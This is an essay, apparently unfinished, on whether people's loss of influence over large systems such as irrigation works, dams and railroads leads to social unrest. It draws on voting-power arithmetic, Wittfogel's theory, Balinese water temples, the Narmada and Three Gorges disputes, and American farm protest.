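# Loss of popular influence over large systems as a cause of social instability

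## What losing influence means and how it could lead to unrest

Political scientists and historians of technology have long asked whether a society becomes less stable when its people depend on large systems that they can no longer shape. These include physical systems such as water works, railways and power grids, administrative ones such as tax offices and benefits agencies, and now advanced AI. The worry is that people will resort to breaking a system's rules if those rules give them no way to change it.

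Protests in the Bolivian city of Cochabamba show why it is hard to tell whether unrest comes from lost influence or from higher prices. In 1999 the national government leased the city's water system to a foreign-led consortium, and a new law threatened the wells that neighbourhood cooperatives had dug and ran. In early 2000 water bills rose steeply. Protesters blockaded the city, a seventeen-year-old died in the clashes, and in April the government cancelled the contract. Residents had lost their say over the water and seen their bills rise within a few months, so this case alone cannot separate the two causes.

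### The channels of influence

Ordinary people, alone or organised, have meaningful influence over a system when their objections or choices have a realistic chance of changing what it does. An illegal strike that forces a change of policy counts under this definition, but a right to send in comments that no official has to answer does not. People exert influence by voting, by complaining or leaving (voice and exit), through leverage and through the local veto. The size of the system affects each of these differently.

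In larger political systems, each vote is less precise as well as carrying less weight. Dahl (2015), in *What Political Institutions Does Large-Scale Democracy Require?*, pointed out that members of a committee or a very small town can decide almost everything directly in their meetings. Citizens of a country can mainly elect the top officials and dismiss them at the next election. Dahl thought this was the only feasible solution, but a highly imperfect one. A national vote also covers many issues at once, so someone furious about the water supply has one ballot for water, taxes, schools and war.

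The terms "voice" and "exit" come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people respond to a failing organisation either by complaining in order to change it (voice) or by leaving it (exit). He began by asking why the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. His explanation was that the customers most likely to complain had moved to the roads, and losing them did little harm to the railway because it could count on public money. Exit can therefore weaken voice. People often cannot leave a large network, since few cities will pay for a second set of water pipes. Voice is also weaker in a national system, because the clerk who hears a complaint can seldom change the rule behind it.

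Leverage is the influence people have because a system needs their work, taxes, skills or obedience. Some people can gain leverage as a system grows. A single worker among a hundred thousand is easy to replace, but a few hundred operators who can switch off a national grid have more leverage than a village blacksmith had. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of why elites concede the vote, the threat of revolt gives people similar influence. People lose leverage when a system stops needing them, which is the central fear in forecasts of gradual disempowerment by AI.

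A local veto is the power of a town, court or landholder to stop a project on land it owns or governs. A canal or power line that crosses fifty districts needs fifty permissions, so governments that want such projects tend to remove the veto through compulsory purchase laws or a national planning authority. The case for removing it gets stronger as the system grows, because the people who benefit come to outnumber the people in its path by thousands to one.

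### The trade-off between influence and capacity

Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte gave this problem its standard form in *Size and Democracy* (1973). They judged political units by citizen effectiveness, the degree to which citizens control the unit's decisions, and system capacity, the unit's ability to respond to what its citizens collectively want. In a village of 500 people, any one villager may swing the decision about where a road goes, but the village can do nothing about a factory that poisons the river upstream. A national government can regulate the factory, but the villager has very little influence over national policy. Dahl and Tufte concluded that no single size is best on both criteria and that different problems call for units of different sizes.

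The trade-off matters because people may give up influence for something they want. Someone with no say over a regional water company that keeps their tap water free of cholera has not obviously made a bad trade, and may not want to reverse it.

The political scientists Røiseland and Vabo accepted that the trade-off may apply to representative institutions but questioned whether it still holds where local government works through networks. There, a municipality's formal size is a weaker guide to what it can do or whom it has to listen to. The objection has some force, but seats in such networks tend to go to organisations, and residents who belong to none gain little from them.

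It is difficult to measure whether people in larger political units feel less able to take part, because people choose where to live. Those who like politics may favour either small towns or big cities. *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy* (2011) attributed the ambiguous results of earlier studies partly to this sorting, and avoided the problem by studying a large municipal reform in Denmark, in which the central government brought about mergers that changed the size of some municipalities but not others. Residents of the enlarged municipalities lost confidence in their own competence as political actors. This supports the claim that people feel less able to take part in larger units, but it doesn't show that the feeling leads to unrest.

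### How much one vote counts

The loss of influence can be calculated. Suppose that *n* = 2*j* + 1 people vote yes or no, and that all but one of them vote as if by tossing a fair coin. The remaining voter decides the result only if the others split *j* to *j*. With three voters, the other two split half the time, so the chance is 50%. With five, it is 6 in 16, or 37.5%. In general, it is (2*j*)!/(*j*!)² divided by 2²ʲ, the number of equally likely ways the others can vote. For large electorates, a standard approximation for factorials reduces this to about 1/√(π*j*), or √(2/(π*n*)), as *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) showed, following Lionel Penrose's original argument.

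The formula gives 2.5% for 1,000 voters and 0.025% for 10 million. A single vote therefore becomes 100 times weaker when the electorate grows 10,000 times larger.

Even this estimate overstates a voter's influence in a large country. If 10 million people tossed coins to decide their votes, the result would almost always fall within a few hundredths of a percentage point of an even split. Real electorates don't behave like that, because events and campaigns push many voters the same way at once. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, much faster than the coin-toss model predicts. In their formula, the chance equals the probability density of an exactly even result, divided by *n*. If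 a party's expected share is 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, that density is about 8. One vote among 1,000 then decides about 0.8% of elections, and one vote among 10 million decides about one election in 1.25 million.

Records of real elections show the same pattern. Mulligan and Hunter (2003) found in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* that one in 15,000 votes in American state legislative elections went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote, compared with one in 89,000 in the larger elections for Congress. In an earlier version of the study, which used 16,577 congressional and 40,036 state returns, they found that very close results are rarer than they would be if voters chose by tossing a coin. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated that the average American had a 1 in 60 million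 chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and about a 1 in 10 million chance in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter.

A short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord, in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), shows that in any election that is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot fall much below 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of voters. The proof assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. Ord added that the number of people who gain from a better result also grows with *n*, so voting can still be worth the trouble. That is a good reason to vote, but it does not give the voter meaningful influence, because someone whose vote secures the better result in one election in a million still has to live with whatever the system does in the others.

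### Why organised groups escape the arithmetic

People can greatly increase their influence by agreeing to vote together. Gelman showed this in a simple model where the members of a bloc first vote among themselves and then all follow their majority. A larger bloc decides more elections, but each member has less influence within it. The size that gives each member the greatest chance of affecting the result is about 1.4 times the square root of the electorate, or about 4,400 people out of 10 million. If everyone else votes by coin toss, a bloc of that size decides 84% of elections, and each member's own chance of affecting the result rises from 0.025% to about 1%.

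The 84% figure depends heavily on the coin-toss assumption. With the more realistic spread of five percentage points, a lone voter decides one election in 1.25 million, and 4,400 people decide roughly one in 300. But a disciplined bloc of 500,000, a twentieth of the electorate, would still decide about two in five. Governments listen to parties, unions and churches that can deliver votes on that scale, and their members have influence in the sense defined above, though none has it alone.

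Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people let others do the work of organising when everyone will benefit anyway, and that small groups with a lot at stake overcome this more easily than large groups with a little. Three hundred landowners on the route of a pipeline will hire a lawyer, while three million customers who each overpay by a few coins a month probably won't. Whether people still have organisations that can act for them therefore matters more than how many people a large system serves. Gelman described voters continually forming and dissolving blocs to protect their voting power, and saw this as a possible source of political instability even if nobody's preferences change. This kind of instability means shifting coalitions, which are much milder than revolt.

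### Size, centralisation and technology

A system's size is the number of people who depend on it, and its centralisation is how few people make its decisions. Email has billions of users and no single operator, while a company town with one landlord and one employer is small but completely centralised. Much of what people resent in large systems may come from centralisation, which a society can reduce without giving up the systems themselves.

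The political theorist Langdon Winner came close to arguing in two works that technology can demand a particular political arrangement. *Autonomous Technology* (1977) described "reverse adaptation", in which people build a system to serve some end and later adjust their ends to suit the system. For example, a utility that has built too many power stations may try to persuade its customers to use more electricity. "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) went further. Its strong claim was that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. Winner's clearest case was the atomic bomb, which a state has to keep under a rigid chain of command. Its weak claim was that a technology may merely be more compatible with some political arrangements than with others, as advocates of solar power said it was with local self-government. Friedrich Engels had made the strong claim about cotton mills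 and railways a century earlier, arguing that machines impose discipline on whoever works them, under socialism as much as under capitalism.

The main objection is that institutions choose how to run systems. Thomas Hughes, in *Networks of Power* (1983), compared the early electrification of Chicago, Berlin and London. The physics was the same in all three, but Chicago ended up with one dominant private company, Berlin with a private company under close agreement with the city, and London, where local authorities guarded their powers, with dozens of small utilities using incompatible equipment. This is strong evidence that electricity does not require central control, but weaker evidence that it does not favour it, because London's arrangement was expensive and Parliament created a central board in 1926 to build a national grid. Engineering seldom dictates who governs a system, but it can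 make some arrangements more expensive than others, and how much people will pay to keep control local depends on politics.

Losing influence also differs from never having had it. Subjects of an empire who never had a say over its canals may feel little resentment about them. People who once ran their own wells can compare the new arrangement with the old one, and psychologists have found that people generally feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Those who ran the wells may also still have their committee, their leaders and the habit of meeting. Loss should therefore be more dangerous than long exclusion, because it leaves people with a stronger grievance and more capacity to act on it. If long-excluded groups revolt just as often, that would be evidence against the theory.

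### The outcomes and the rival explanations

Social instability can mean mass protest, political violence, the fall of a government or the breakdown of a state, which differ greatly in severity. A state has broken down when it can no longer tax, police or hold its territory. Losing a scheduled election does not count as the fall of a government here, because the voting channel is working as intended. In Cochabamba there was mass protest and some violence, but the government survived.

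Four hypotheses compete to explain what follows when people lose influence over a system they depend on.

1. Loss of influence produces revolt. Protest should then come soon after the loss, the protesters should demand a say as well as relief, and places that kept their influence should stay calmer under the same hardship.
2. Loss of influence produces resignation. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa studied an Appalachian valley where a London-based company owned most of the land, and argued that repeated defeat had taught people to stop objecting, and in time to stop seeing the matter as one they could object to.
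3. Loss of influence produces calm followed by sudden collapse. People hide their discontent until they see others showing theirs, as in Timur Kuran's account of preference falsification, and a regime that looked secure falls within weeks.
4. Unrest comes from material harm, and influence matters little. Protest should then follow prices, jobs and hunger, and people with no say in a system that serves them well should leave it alone.

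The collapse hypothesis is the easiest to misuse, because any quiet society can be described as close to revolt. Supporting it requires evidence of hidden discontent from before the collapse, such as diaries, secret police reports or anonymous surveys. The weakness of the material hypothesis is that lost influence may lead to revolt through material harm, since people without influence often suffer more of it. Finding that protesters were angry about prices therefore does not show that influence was irrelevant. Timing helps to separate the effects of harm and lost influence, as do comparisons between places that suffered the same harm but had different degrees of popular influence. Nationalism and the decisions of elites can also bring down a government whose people had lost their influence, even if that loss had little to do with its fall.

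These hypotheses can't be tested fairly by studying only revolts. If 100 towns lost control of their water supply, 100 kept it, and each group had ten uprisings, then losing control made no difference. Yet a historian who studied only the ten uprisings in the first group would find lost control behind every one and could argue persuasively that it caused them. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in 1990 how seriously this problem affects actual research. Theda Skocpol had explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by pressure from foreign rivals, but Geddes found Latin American countries that had suffered serious foreign threats or defeats and had no revolution. Cases without revolt are harder to find because a district that gives up without a fight leaves few newspaper reports and no trials, so the surviving record overrepresents revolts even before historians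 choose which cases to study.

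## Irrigation states and large dams

Large irrigation works were among the first systems on which millions of people depended, and the best-known theory about them predicts stability. In *Oriental Despotism*, Wittfogel (1957) argued that societies living from such works, among them ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Inca Peru, fell under governments that no group outside them could restrain. Wittfogel, a German historian of China and former Communist, also used the book to attack the Soviet Union. He predicted that irrigation states would outlast any number of revolts and change only when an outside power broke them.

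### Wittfogel's argument

Wittfogel thought that small-scale irrigation, such as a ditch that neighbours can dig from a stream by themselves, did not lead to despotism. But watering or draining a large river plain takes thousands of people working at the same time. In nineteenth-century Egypt, everyone liable for forced labour worked on the canals of the ruler Mehmed Ali, in four shifts of 45 days each. Officials had to list these people, decide whom to take, march them to the site, feed them and supply them with straw, timber and stone. Wittfogel argued that whoever controlled such an organisation was better placed than anyone else to take supreme power.

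Officials who had counted people for canal work could also tax them and draft them into the army, and could put the same labour gangs to work on roads, walls and palaces. In medieval and early modern Europe, nobles, the Church and self-governing towns were strong enough to limit the power of kings. In Wittfogel's account, irrigation states kept landowners, priests and merchants from organising on that scale, which made the state "stronger than society".

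People in irrigation states had no lawful way to resist the government. Some rebellions succeeded, but the new ruler governed much as the old one had. Frequent violence at the top tended to make a regime harsher, and civil wars left commoners with heavier burdens. Villages kept some freedom only because supervising everything would have cost the state more than it brought in. Wittfogel called this a "beggars' democracy", in which people could run the affairs that did not matter to the government.

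The working conditions that Wittfogel described suggest why peasants had no leverage over a state that depended so heavily on their labour. Officials conscripted them for a few weeks or months, unpaid or at a wage the government fixed, kept them under near-military discipline, and then sent them home to scattered villages. A system's need for people's work gives them influence only if they can withhold that work together, and these workers rarely could.

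Wittfogel also conceded that democratic and aristocratic governments had run huge public works without becoming autocracies, and that nothing technical prevented several officials from sharing control of an irrigation state. This weakens the theory, because it means canals lead to despotism only where no rival group is strong enough to prevent it. That is closer to Winner's weak claim, that a technology suits some political arrangements better than others, than to his strong one.

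### The archaeological objection

Archaeologists objected that the theory had the order of events wrong. Robert McCormick Adams, who mapped ancient settlements and watercourses in southern Iraq, argued in *The Evolution of Urban Society* (1966) that the first Mesopotamian cities relied on natural river channels and short canals that local people could maintain. The large planned canal networks came thousands of years later, under empires that already existed.

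*Early Hydraulic Civilization in Egypt* (Butzer 1976) reached a similar conclusion about the Nile. The annual flood filled natural basins on either side of the river, and farmers improved them with banks and ditches, one basin at a time. This work did not need a national bureaucracy, and Butzer found no sign that one had run it. The anthropologist Edmund Leach made a related point in 1959 about Sri Lanka, where villagers went on farming with their own small reservoirs after the medieval kingdom collapsed and its great reservoirs fell into ruin.

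Local irrigation works therefore came before the state, and most of the large ones came after it. Blattman's *The case against “oriental despotism”* quotes the historian J. G. Manning's conclusion that Egypt had "no causal link between the control of irrigation and authoritarian rule". The archaeology is strong evidence against irrigation as the origin of the state, but weaker evidence on whether existing rulers and landowners could use water to increase their power over everyone else.

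### Irrigation and autocracy today

*Irrigation and Autocracy* (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2012) accepts that states came first and asks whether countries with a history of irrigation are more autocratic today. It compares countries by how much they could gain from irrigation, which depends on climate and soil. Comparing them by the canals they actually have would be misleading, because a strong autocracy may simply be better at building canals.

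The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization divided the world into a grid and estimated how much farmers could harvest in each cell with rain alone and with as much water as the crops could use. A country's irrigation potential is the share of its farmable land on which irrigation would more than double the yield. It is 1 for Egypt and Turkmenistan, 0.54 for Jordan and 0 for Denmark and the United Kingdom. Bentzen and colleagues chose doubling as the threshold because it best matched where people had irrigated in 312 premodern farming societies, although the correlation was only 0.31.

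An earlier version of Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) compared each country's irrigation potential with its average score from 1991 to 2010 on Polity, an index of democracy that runs from −10 to +10. Across 160 countries, those with full irrigation potential scored 9.7 points lower than those with none. Most estimates that allowed for other differences, such as continent and the share of farmable land, were around seven points. Algeria has an irrigation potential of 0.79 and Turkey 0.08, so a seven-point effect implies a gap of about five points between them, which was the actual gap in 2010. The final version put the full effect at about six points.

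Many dry countries also depend on oil revenue, which can by itself make a state autocratic. The result barely changed when Bentzen and colleagues controlled for oil production. It also held among former colonies, though the effect there was about half as large as in countries that had never been colonies.

Bentzen and colleagues favoured an explanation that has more to do with landlords than with a despot's officials. Digging canals in a desert was expensive, so a rich family could own the only water supply for miles around, along with the land it made fertile. They quoted an observer of Persia in the 1920s, who described tenants who came for the water and were "easily reduced to virtual slavery". Such families had much to lose from democracy and the means to resist it. Irrigation also made harvests easier to predict. Egyptian officials could set taxes in advance from the height of the flood,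 so rulers had less need to bargain with taxpayers by offering them a say in government. Bentzen and colleagues also found that land was more unequally divided where farming had depended on irrigation, which fits their explanation.

The study shows that autocracies did not create the pattern by building canals, because governments do not choose their climate. But dry land may also affect politics in other ways, such as through trade routes or the presence of nomadic armies, and the method cannot fully separate these effects from those of irrigation. Countries with low Polity scores can also have serious unrest. Egypt has the highest possible irrigation potential, and mass protests brought down President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, just after the period studied. The army removed his elected successor two years later. This return to authoritarian rule fits Wittfogel's view that revolts replace rulers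 but leave the system in place.

### Failed floods and revolts in ancient Egypt

Dated records from Egypt under the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that ruled from 305 to 30 BCE, show when people revolted. Manning, Ludlow and colleagues (2017), in *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict*, compared those dates with the dates of volcanic eruptions, which can be identified from sulphate layers in polar ice. Large eruptions put sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight and weaken the monsoon rains that feed the Nile. Flood measurements from 622 to 1902 CE confirm the effect, since the summer flood averaged 22 centimetres lower in eruption years. Comments on the flood in Ptolemaic papyri also support it.

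Manning and colleagues analysed a 260-year period that contained sixteen eruption years and ten known outbreaks of revolt. Three revolts began in an eruption year, and five more began within two years after one. Eruption years and the two years after each cover at most 48 of the 260 years, so chance alone would put about two of the ten revolts there. The sample is small and the date of one revolt is uncertain, but the association remains significant with either possible date or with that revolt left out.

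The timing suggests that hunger and unpayable taxes set off the revolts. Egyptians had no more say over Ptolemaic rule in good flood years than in bad ones, so lost influence cannot explain why revolts clustered after eruptions. Exclusion may still explain why hungry people turned on the government. Manning and colleagues described failed floods as a trigger and listed resentment of the Greek elite and heavy taxation among the background causes. They did not compare districts that had equally poor floods but differed in how much say people had, which would be needed to tell how much exclusion mattered.

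Food relief may have prevented some revolts. After volcanic eruptions in 46 and 44 BCE, Cleopatra released grain from state stores. In the 240s BCE, Ptolemy III broke off a successful war in the Near East to deal with unrest at home, and later imported grain at great expense. The account of the imports comes from a decree by priests praising the king. It may flatter him, but it shows that the court wanted people to know it had fed them.

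The most serious revolt began around Thebes in 207 BCE, two years after an eruption, and lasted twenty years. The state partly broke down, and tax receipts disappear from the areas it had lost. But the Ptolemaic dynasty recovered and survived for another century and a half, until Rome conquered it. Wittfogel's theory roughly predicts this stability, although the revolts show how much force and grain it could take to maintain.

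### Bali's water temples

Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali ran a large irrigation network that Wittfogel believed was under central control. He relied on old irrigation codes that gave the ruler and his revenue minister the key decisions about when to flood the fields. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing later did fieldwork there and described a very different system in *Priests and Programmers* (1991). Farmers who shared a water source belonged to an association called a *subak*, and subaks that drew on the same river met at water temples to agree on when each would plant. Priests at a temple beside the island's crater lake had authority over the whole system, but farmers' representatives made most decisions valley by valley.

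The schedule had to both share out water and control pests. There wouldn't be enough water if every farmer planted at the same time, but if they all planted at different times, rats and insects could move from field to field and always find food. The best arrangement was for groups of neighbouring subaks to plant and harvest together, while other groups did so at a different time.

Pests gave downstream farmers some leverage over those upstream, who received water first and had no immediate need to share it. If upstream farmers took too much, those below had to plant at other times, and pests that bred there would spread uphill. In 1993, Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer simulated 172 subaks on two Balinese rivers. When each subak copied the neighbour with the best harvest, clusters much like the real temple groups soon emerged without a central planner.

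In the 1970s the Indonesian government overrode the temple schedules, promoting fast-growing rice and urging farmers to plant as often as they could. Water scheduling broke down, and insects and plant viruses destroyed much of the crop. Many farmers went back to planting together, and by the late 1980s the Asian Development Bank, which had financed new irrigation works on the island, acknowledged the value of the temples. Varenne, in *Fateful consequences of irrigated agriculture*, judged that the rituals had managed water better than colonial or World Bank experts.

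The farmers had lost control over a system they had run for centuries and had suffered as a result, yet they did not revolt. They may have had an easier remedy, because they still had their temples and could resume the old schedules once the harvests failed. Fear is another likely reason. In 1965 and 1966, soldiers and militias had killed perhaps 80,000 suspected Communists on Bali, about one in twenty of the island's people, and the regime that came to power in those months still ruled.

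Historians also disagree about how independent the farmers had been. Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin argued in 2003 that Balinese kings played a larger part in irrigation and its temples than Lansing thought. Even if she is right, the events of the 1970s show that the farmers' knowledge mattered. A large network can run on decisions made valley by valley, and centralising those decisions can make it work worse.

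### Who gains and who loses from a dam

Modern dams fit Wittfogel's description better than most ancient canals did. Engineers and ministers choose the site, usually only a state can raise the money, and people living in the valley have to leave. *Dams* (Duflo and Pande, 2007) examines who benefits from large irrigation dams in India. Simply comparing districts with and without dams could mislead, because governments may favour places that are already prospering or have political connections. The paper therefore uses the slope of the rivers. Some slopes suit dams much better than others, so slope helps predict where a state will build, and it doesn't depend on a district's recent fortunes.

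Downstream from a dam, farm production rose, harvests depended less on rainfall, and rural poverty fell. In the district where the dam stood, production did not rise by a statistically significant amount, harvests became more variable, and poverty increased. Duflo and Pande concluded that neither markets nor the state had compensated the losers. Overall, the dams barely repaid their cost and, by Duflo and Pande's estimate, increased total poverty.

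This division of gains and losses makes unrest less likely to spread. People who lose their land have good reason to protest, but they usually have fewer votes than the people who receive the water and so have reason to defend the dam. The families in the reservoir area probably lost far more than the district averages indicate, because a district is large and includes many people who kept their homes.

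### The Narmada dispute

The Narmada River flows west across central India, through Madhya Pradesh, along the edge of Maharashtra and into Gujarat. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru laid a foundation stone for a dam there in 1961, but the states spent years arguing over the water. In 1979 a tribunal fixed the height of the Sardar Sarovar dam in Gujarat at about 139 metres and ordered that families who lost more than a quarter of their land should receive new land. The villagers had no part in the case, which was between the states. Many belonged to tribal communities that had farmed forest land for generations without legal title, so they did not legally own much of what they stood to lose.

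At first, activists in the valley mostly asked for information and fair resettlement. At the end of 1987, Gujarat offered two hectares of land even to people without title and to adult sons. ARCH-Vahini, a group that had fought for the Gujarati villagers, accepted the offer and helped carry it out. Villagers in Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra did not get the same terms from their own governments. Many of them joined the movement led by Medha Patkar, later called the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement). In 1988, the movement began to oppose the dam altogether.

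The split suggests that material terms mattered a great deal, because a better offer ended much of the opposition in Gujarat. But compensation was not the only issue. One of the movement's slogans was "our rule in our villages", and some families refused to leave even as the water reached their houses.

The protesters had more success abroad than at home. The World Bank had agreed in 1985 to lend $450 million for the project, and Patkar's allies lobbied the foreign governments that fund the Bank. In 1991 the Bank commissioned an independent review led by Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme. Its report, published in June 1992, found that at least 100,000 people in 245 villages lived in the area to be flooded, and that the states could not resettle them properly in the circumstances at the time. It advised the Bank to step back from the project. The Bank stayed in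 the project under stricter conditions until March 1993, when India gave up the rest of the loan.

The campaign had changed a powerful lender's behavior, and later that year the Bank set up a permanent panel to hear complaints from people its projects harm. But ending the loan did not stop the dam, because Gujarat found other funding. In Hirschman's terms, the Bank's exit also left the villagers with less voice, because the Bank was the one partner in the project that foreign critics could easily pressure.

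The dam's opponents turned next to India's Supreme Court, which halted work on the wall in 1995. In October 2000 the court voted two to one to let construction resume, on condition that resettlement kept pace. Gujarat's main parties all supported the dam, which promised water to dry regions with millions of voters. When Patkar fasted in 2006 against raising it, the state's chief minister, Narendra Modi, fasted in favour. Modi inaugurated the completed dam as prime minister in September 2017. Earlier that year the court had ordered payments of six million rupees to each of 681 families still waiting for land.

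### Three Gorges

China moved far more people with much less open conflict. The Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze displaced about 1.3 million people, by the official count, and flooded all or part of thirteen cities. The main public debate took place before construction began. In early 1989, the journalist Dai Qing published *Yangtze! Yangtze!*, a collection of criticisms by scientists and officials. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests that June, the government banned the book and jailed her for ten months. When the national legislature voted on the dam in 1992, 1,767 delegates supported it, but about a third voted against, abstained or did not vote. This was highly unusual for a body that normally approves whatever the leadership proposes.

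The people who had to move could not challenge the project, but they could petition over how officials carried it out. Some did, often accusing local officials of stealing the compensation money. In 2001 the police arrested four farmers from Yunyang county who had taken such complaints to higher authorities, and courts sentenced them to two or three years in prison. The reservoir began to fill in 2003. In 2011 the central government admitted that the project had left urgent problems, including the need to secure a living for the people who had been moved.

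### Why neither dispute shook the state

Both states survived the disputes easily, partly because the displaced were only about one in a thousand people in China and, above Sardar Sarovar, roughly one in eight thousand people in India. They lived far from the capital, and their work was not essential to it. Resettlement also made it harder for them to act together, because it scattered neighbours among new villages and, in China, sometimes among distant provinces. Once their valleys were flooded, they could not win them back, whereas people who oppose a tax or a water price can still hope to reverse it.

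Political institutions affected how people protested. The Narmada movement could argue its case through India's courts, press and elections for thirty years, and it stayed largely non-violent, though the same elections allowed Gujarat's majority to outvote it. In China the threat of prison discouraged people from organising, so the quiet around Three Gorges is poor evidence that they were content. Both governments could also present their dam as a national achievement and so gain support from nationalism, which has helped to bring down other states.

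People in China sometimes took the risk of protesting against other dams. In 2004, tens of thousands of people in Hanyuan county, Sichuan, protested against poor compensation for the Pubugou dam. Some died in clashes with the police, and the government suspended work for about a year before finishing the dam. A much smaller campaign in the same province had succeeded in 2003, when officials dropped plans for a dam near Dujiangyan, an irrigation system more than two thousand years old. Andrew Mertha compared the two disputes in *China's Water Warriors* (2008) and attributed the different outcomes to allies inside the state. Heritage officials and journalists had opposed the dam near Dujiangyan, but the Hanyuan farmers had no comparable support.

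## Railroads and farm protest in the United States, 1867–1896

American farmers were far more numerous than the people displaced by dams, who were too few to threaten a government. In 1870 about half of the country's workers were in agriculture, and most of the men among them could vote. Over the next three decades they fought the railroads that carried their crops, mostly peacefully, through farmers' clubs, state laws, cooperatives and finally a party of their own. Railroad workers, who depended on the same companies for their wages, twice stopped the trains in strikes that left more than a hundred people dead.

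### How a farmer came to depend on one railroad

A railroad made it profitable to grow wheat on prairie land far from any river, but it also became the farmer's only practical way to sell the crop. In *Populism and the First Wave of Globalization*, Klein, Persson and Sharp (2023) used estimates of 23.1 cents to move a ton one mile by wagon and 0.63 cents by rail. At those rates, taking wheat 50 miles by wagon to a rival line would have cost about 35 cents a bushel, compared with about one cent by train. In the mid-1890s a farmer often got 50 or 60 cents a bushel.

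Most farmers also had to sell soon after the harvest, because they had debts to repay and little room to store grain. Farmers in Dakota complained that freight took a third of the price of their wheat and as much as half the price of their corn and oats (Eichengreen, Haines and colleagues, *Populists at the Polls*, 2017).

Before the grain reached a train, it usually passed through an elevator, a tall warehouse that stored loose grain in bins. The operator weighed each load, graded its quality and mixed it with other farmers' grain of the same grade. Small stations often had only one elevator, so a farmer who thought the grade was too low had nowhere else to take the grain. Chicago was another bottleneck, where nine firms together fixed the storage charges for grain from much of the Midwest, according to the University of Groningen's *Munn v. Illinois*, a short account of the lawsuit that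 followed.

Many places had borrowed money to attract a railroad, because a town without one could decline, and some were still repaying the bonds when the complaints began. Few had tried to keep railroads out in the way that some American towns now try to keep out data centres.

### Why a shorter journey could cost more

Railroads sometimes charged more to carry goods a short distance than a long one. The best-known example comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886). The Wabash company charged $39 to carry a 26,000-pound carload from Peoria, Illinois, to New York. On the same day it agreed to carry a carload of the same weight and class from Gilman for $65, although Gilman was 86 miles nearer New York on the same line. For corn, at 56 pounds to the bushel, these charges equal 8.4 cents a bushel from Peoria and 14 cents from Gilman.

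The likely reason was competition. Peoria had a navigable river and several railroads, while Gilman was a small prairie town with fewer alternatives. A railroad has to pay interest on its track and stations however many cars it runs. Suppose for illustration that one more car to New York adds $30 in fuel, wages and wear, and that a rival at Peoria offers to take it for $40. The Wabash gains by charging $39, because that leaves $9 towards its fixed costs. At Gilman it can charge $65 and have $35 left over.

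Railroads correctly replied that large, regular shipments on busy through routes cost them less per bushel. Forbidding them to charge Gilman more than Peoria would not necessarily have helped Gilman, since a company could comply by raising the Peoria rate. But the rate a Gilman shipper paid still depended on how easily he could take his business elsewhere.

### The Grange and the state rate laws

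Oliver Kelley, a clerk at the federal Department of Agriculture, founded the Grange in 1867 as a secret society for farmers, with rituals, lectures and picnics. It grew slowly until the early 1870s, when falling farm prices and anger at the railroads led many more farmers to join. By 1875 it had more than 750,000 members. Local granges pooled their orders for machinery and supplies, which let members avoid some merchants. The granges could not build a competing railroad, so they turned to their state legislatures.

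Between 1871 and 1874, Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed laws to limit what railroads could charge. Illinois treated charging more for a shorter distance as evidence of unjust discrimination, which carried fines of up to $5,000 and triple damages for the customer. Wisconsin cut freight rates by about a quarter. The president of one large railroad there called the law confiscation and told the governor that his company would disregard it.

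Voting worked at the state level because farmers made up a large share of the electorate and had allies. George Miller argued in *Railroads and the Granger Laws* (1971) that merchants in towns with unfavourable rates did as much as the Grange to get the laws passed. The railroad companies blamed the laws for a halt in construction, although a depression that began in 1873 was also responsible. By 1878 Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa had repealed their strictest rules.

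In March 1877, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Illinois's limit on storage charges by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois*, rejecting a challenge from the owners of a Chicago grain elevator. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who put their property to a use on which the public depends must accept public control of that use for as long as they continue it. The elevator owners wanted judges to decide what charge was reasonable. Waite answered that legislatures could set the maximum, and that for protection against abuse of this power people "must resort to the polls, not to the courts". The ruling left farmers free to seek limits on charges through elections, where they had the most influence.

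### The strike of 1877

Railroad workers had no comparable success. In July 1877, four months after *Munn*, the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad cut wages by 10%, its second cut in less than a year. Crews at Martinsburg, West Virginia, refused to let freight trains leave. The strike spread to Pittsburgh, Chicago and St Louis, largely without a union to direct it, and by common estimates stopped about half of the nation's freight. In Pittsburgh, militia from Philadelphia shot into a crowd and killed about twenty people, and rioters burned more than a hundred locomotives. President Rutherford Hayes sent federal troops, who helped break the strike. Historians usually estimate that about 100 people died in the strike as a whole.

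The strike began over wage cuts, after nearly four years of depression. The workers had leverage, as coal miners would have later, because the economy could not run for long without trains. But they lacked an organisation that could negotiate a settlement, and few companies would have bargained with one. Farmers had won laws from their legislatures during the same depression, while the workers had won almost nothing. This contrast supports the idea that hardship is more likely to cause unrest when people have no effective way to object. The comparison is imperfect, because the strike took place in cities with many unemployed people and nervous militias.

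Farmers sometimes turned to violence too. At Mussel Slough in California in 1880, seven men died after a gunfight over land that settlers had farmed for years. A federal court had ruled that the land belonged to the Southern Pacific Railroad.

### From the states to Congress

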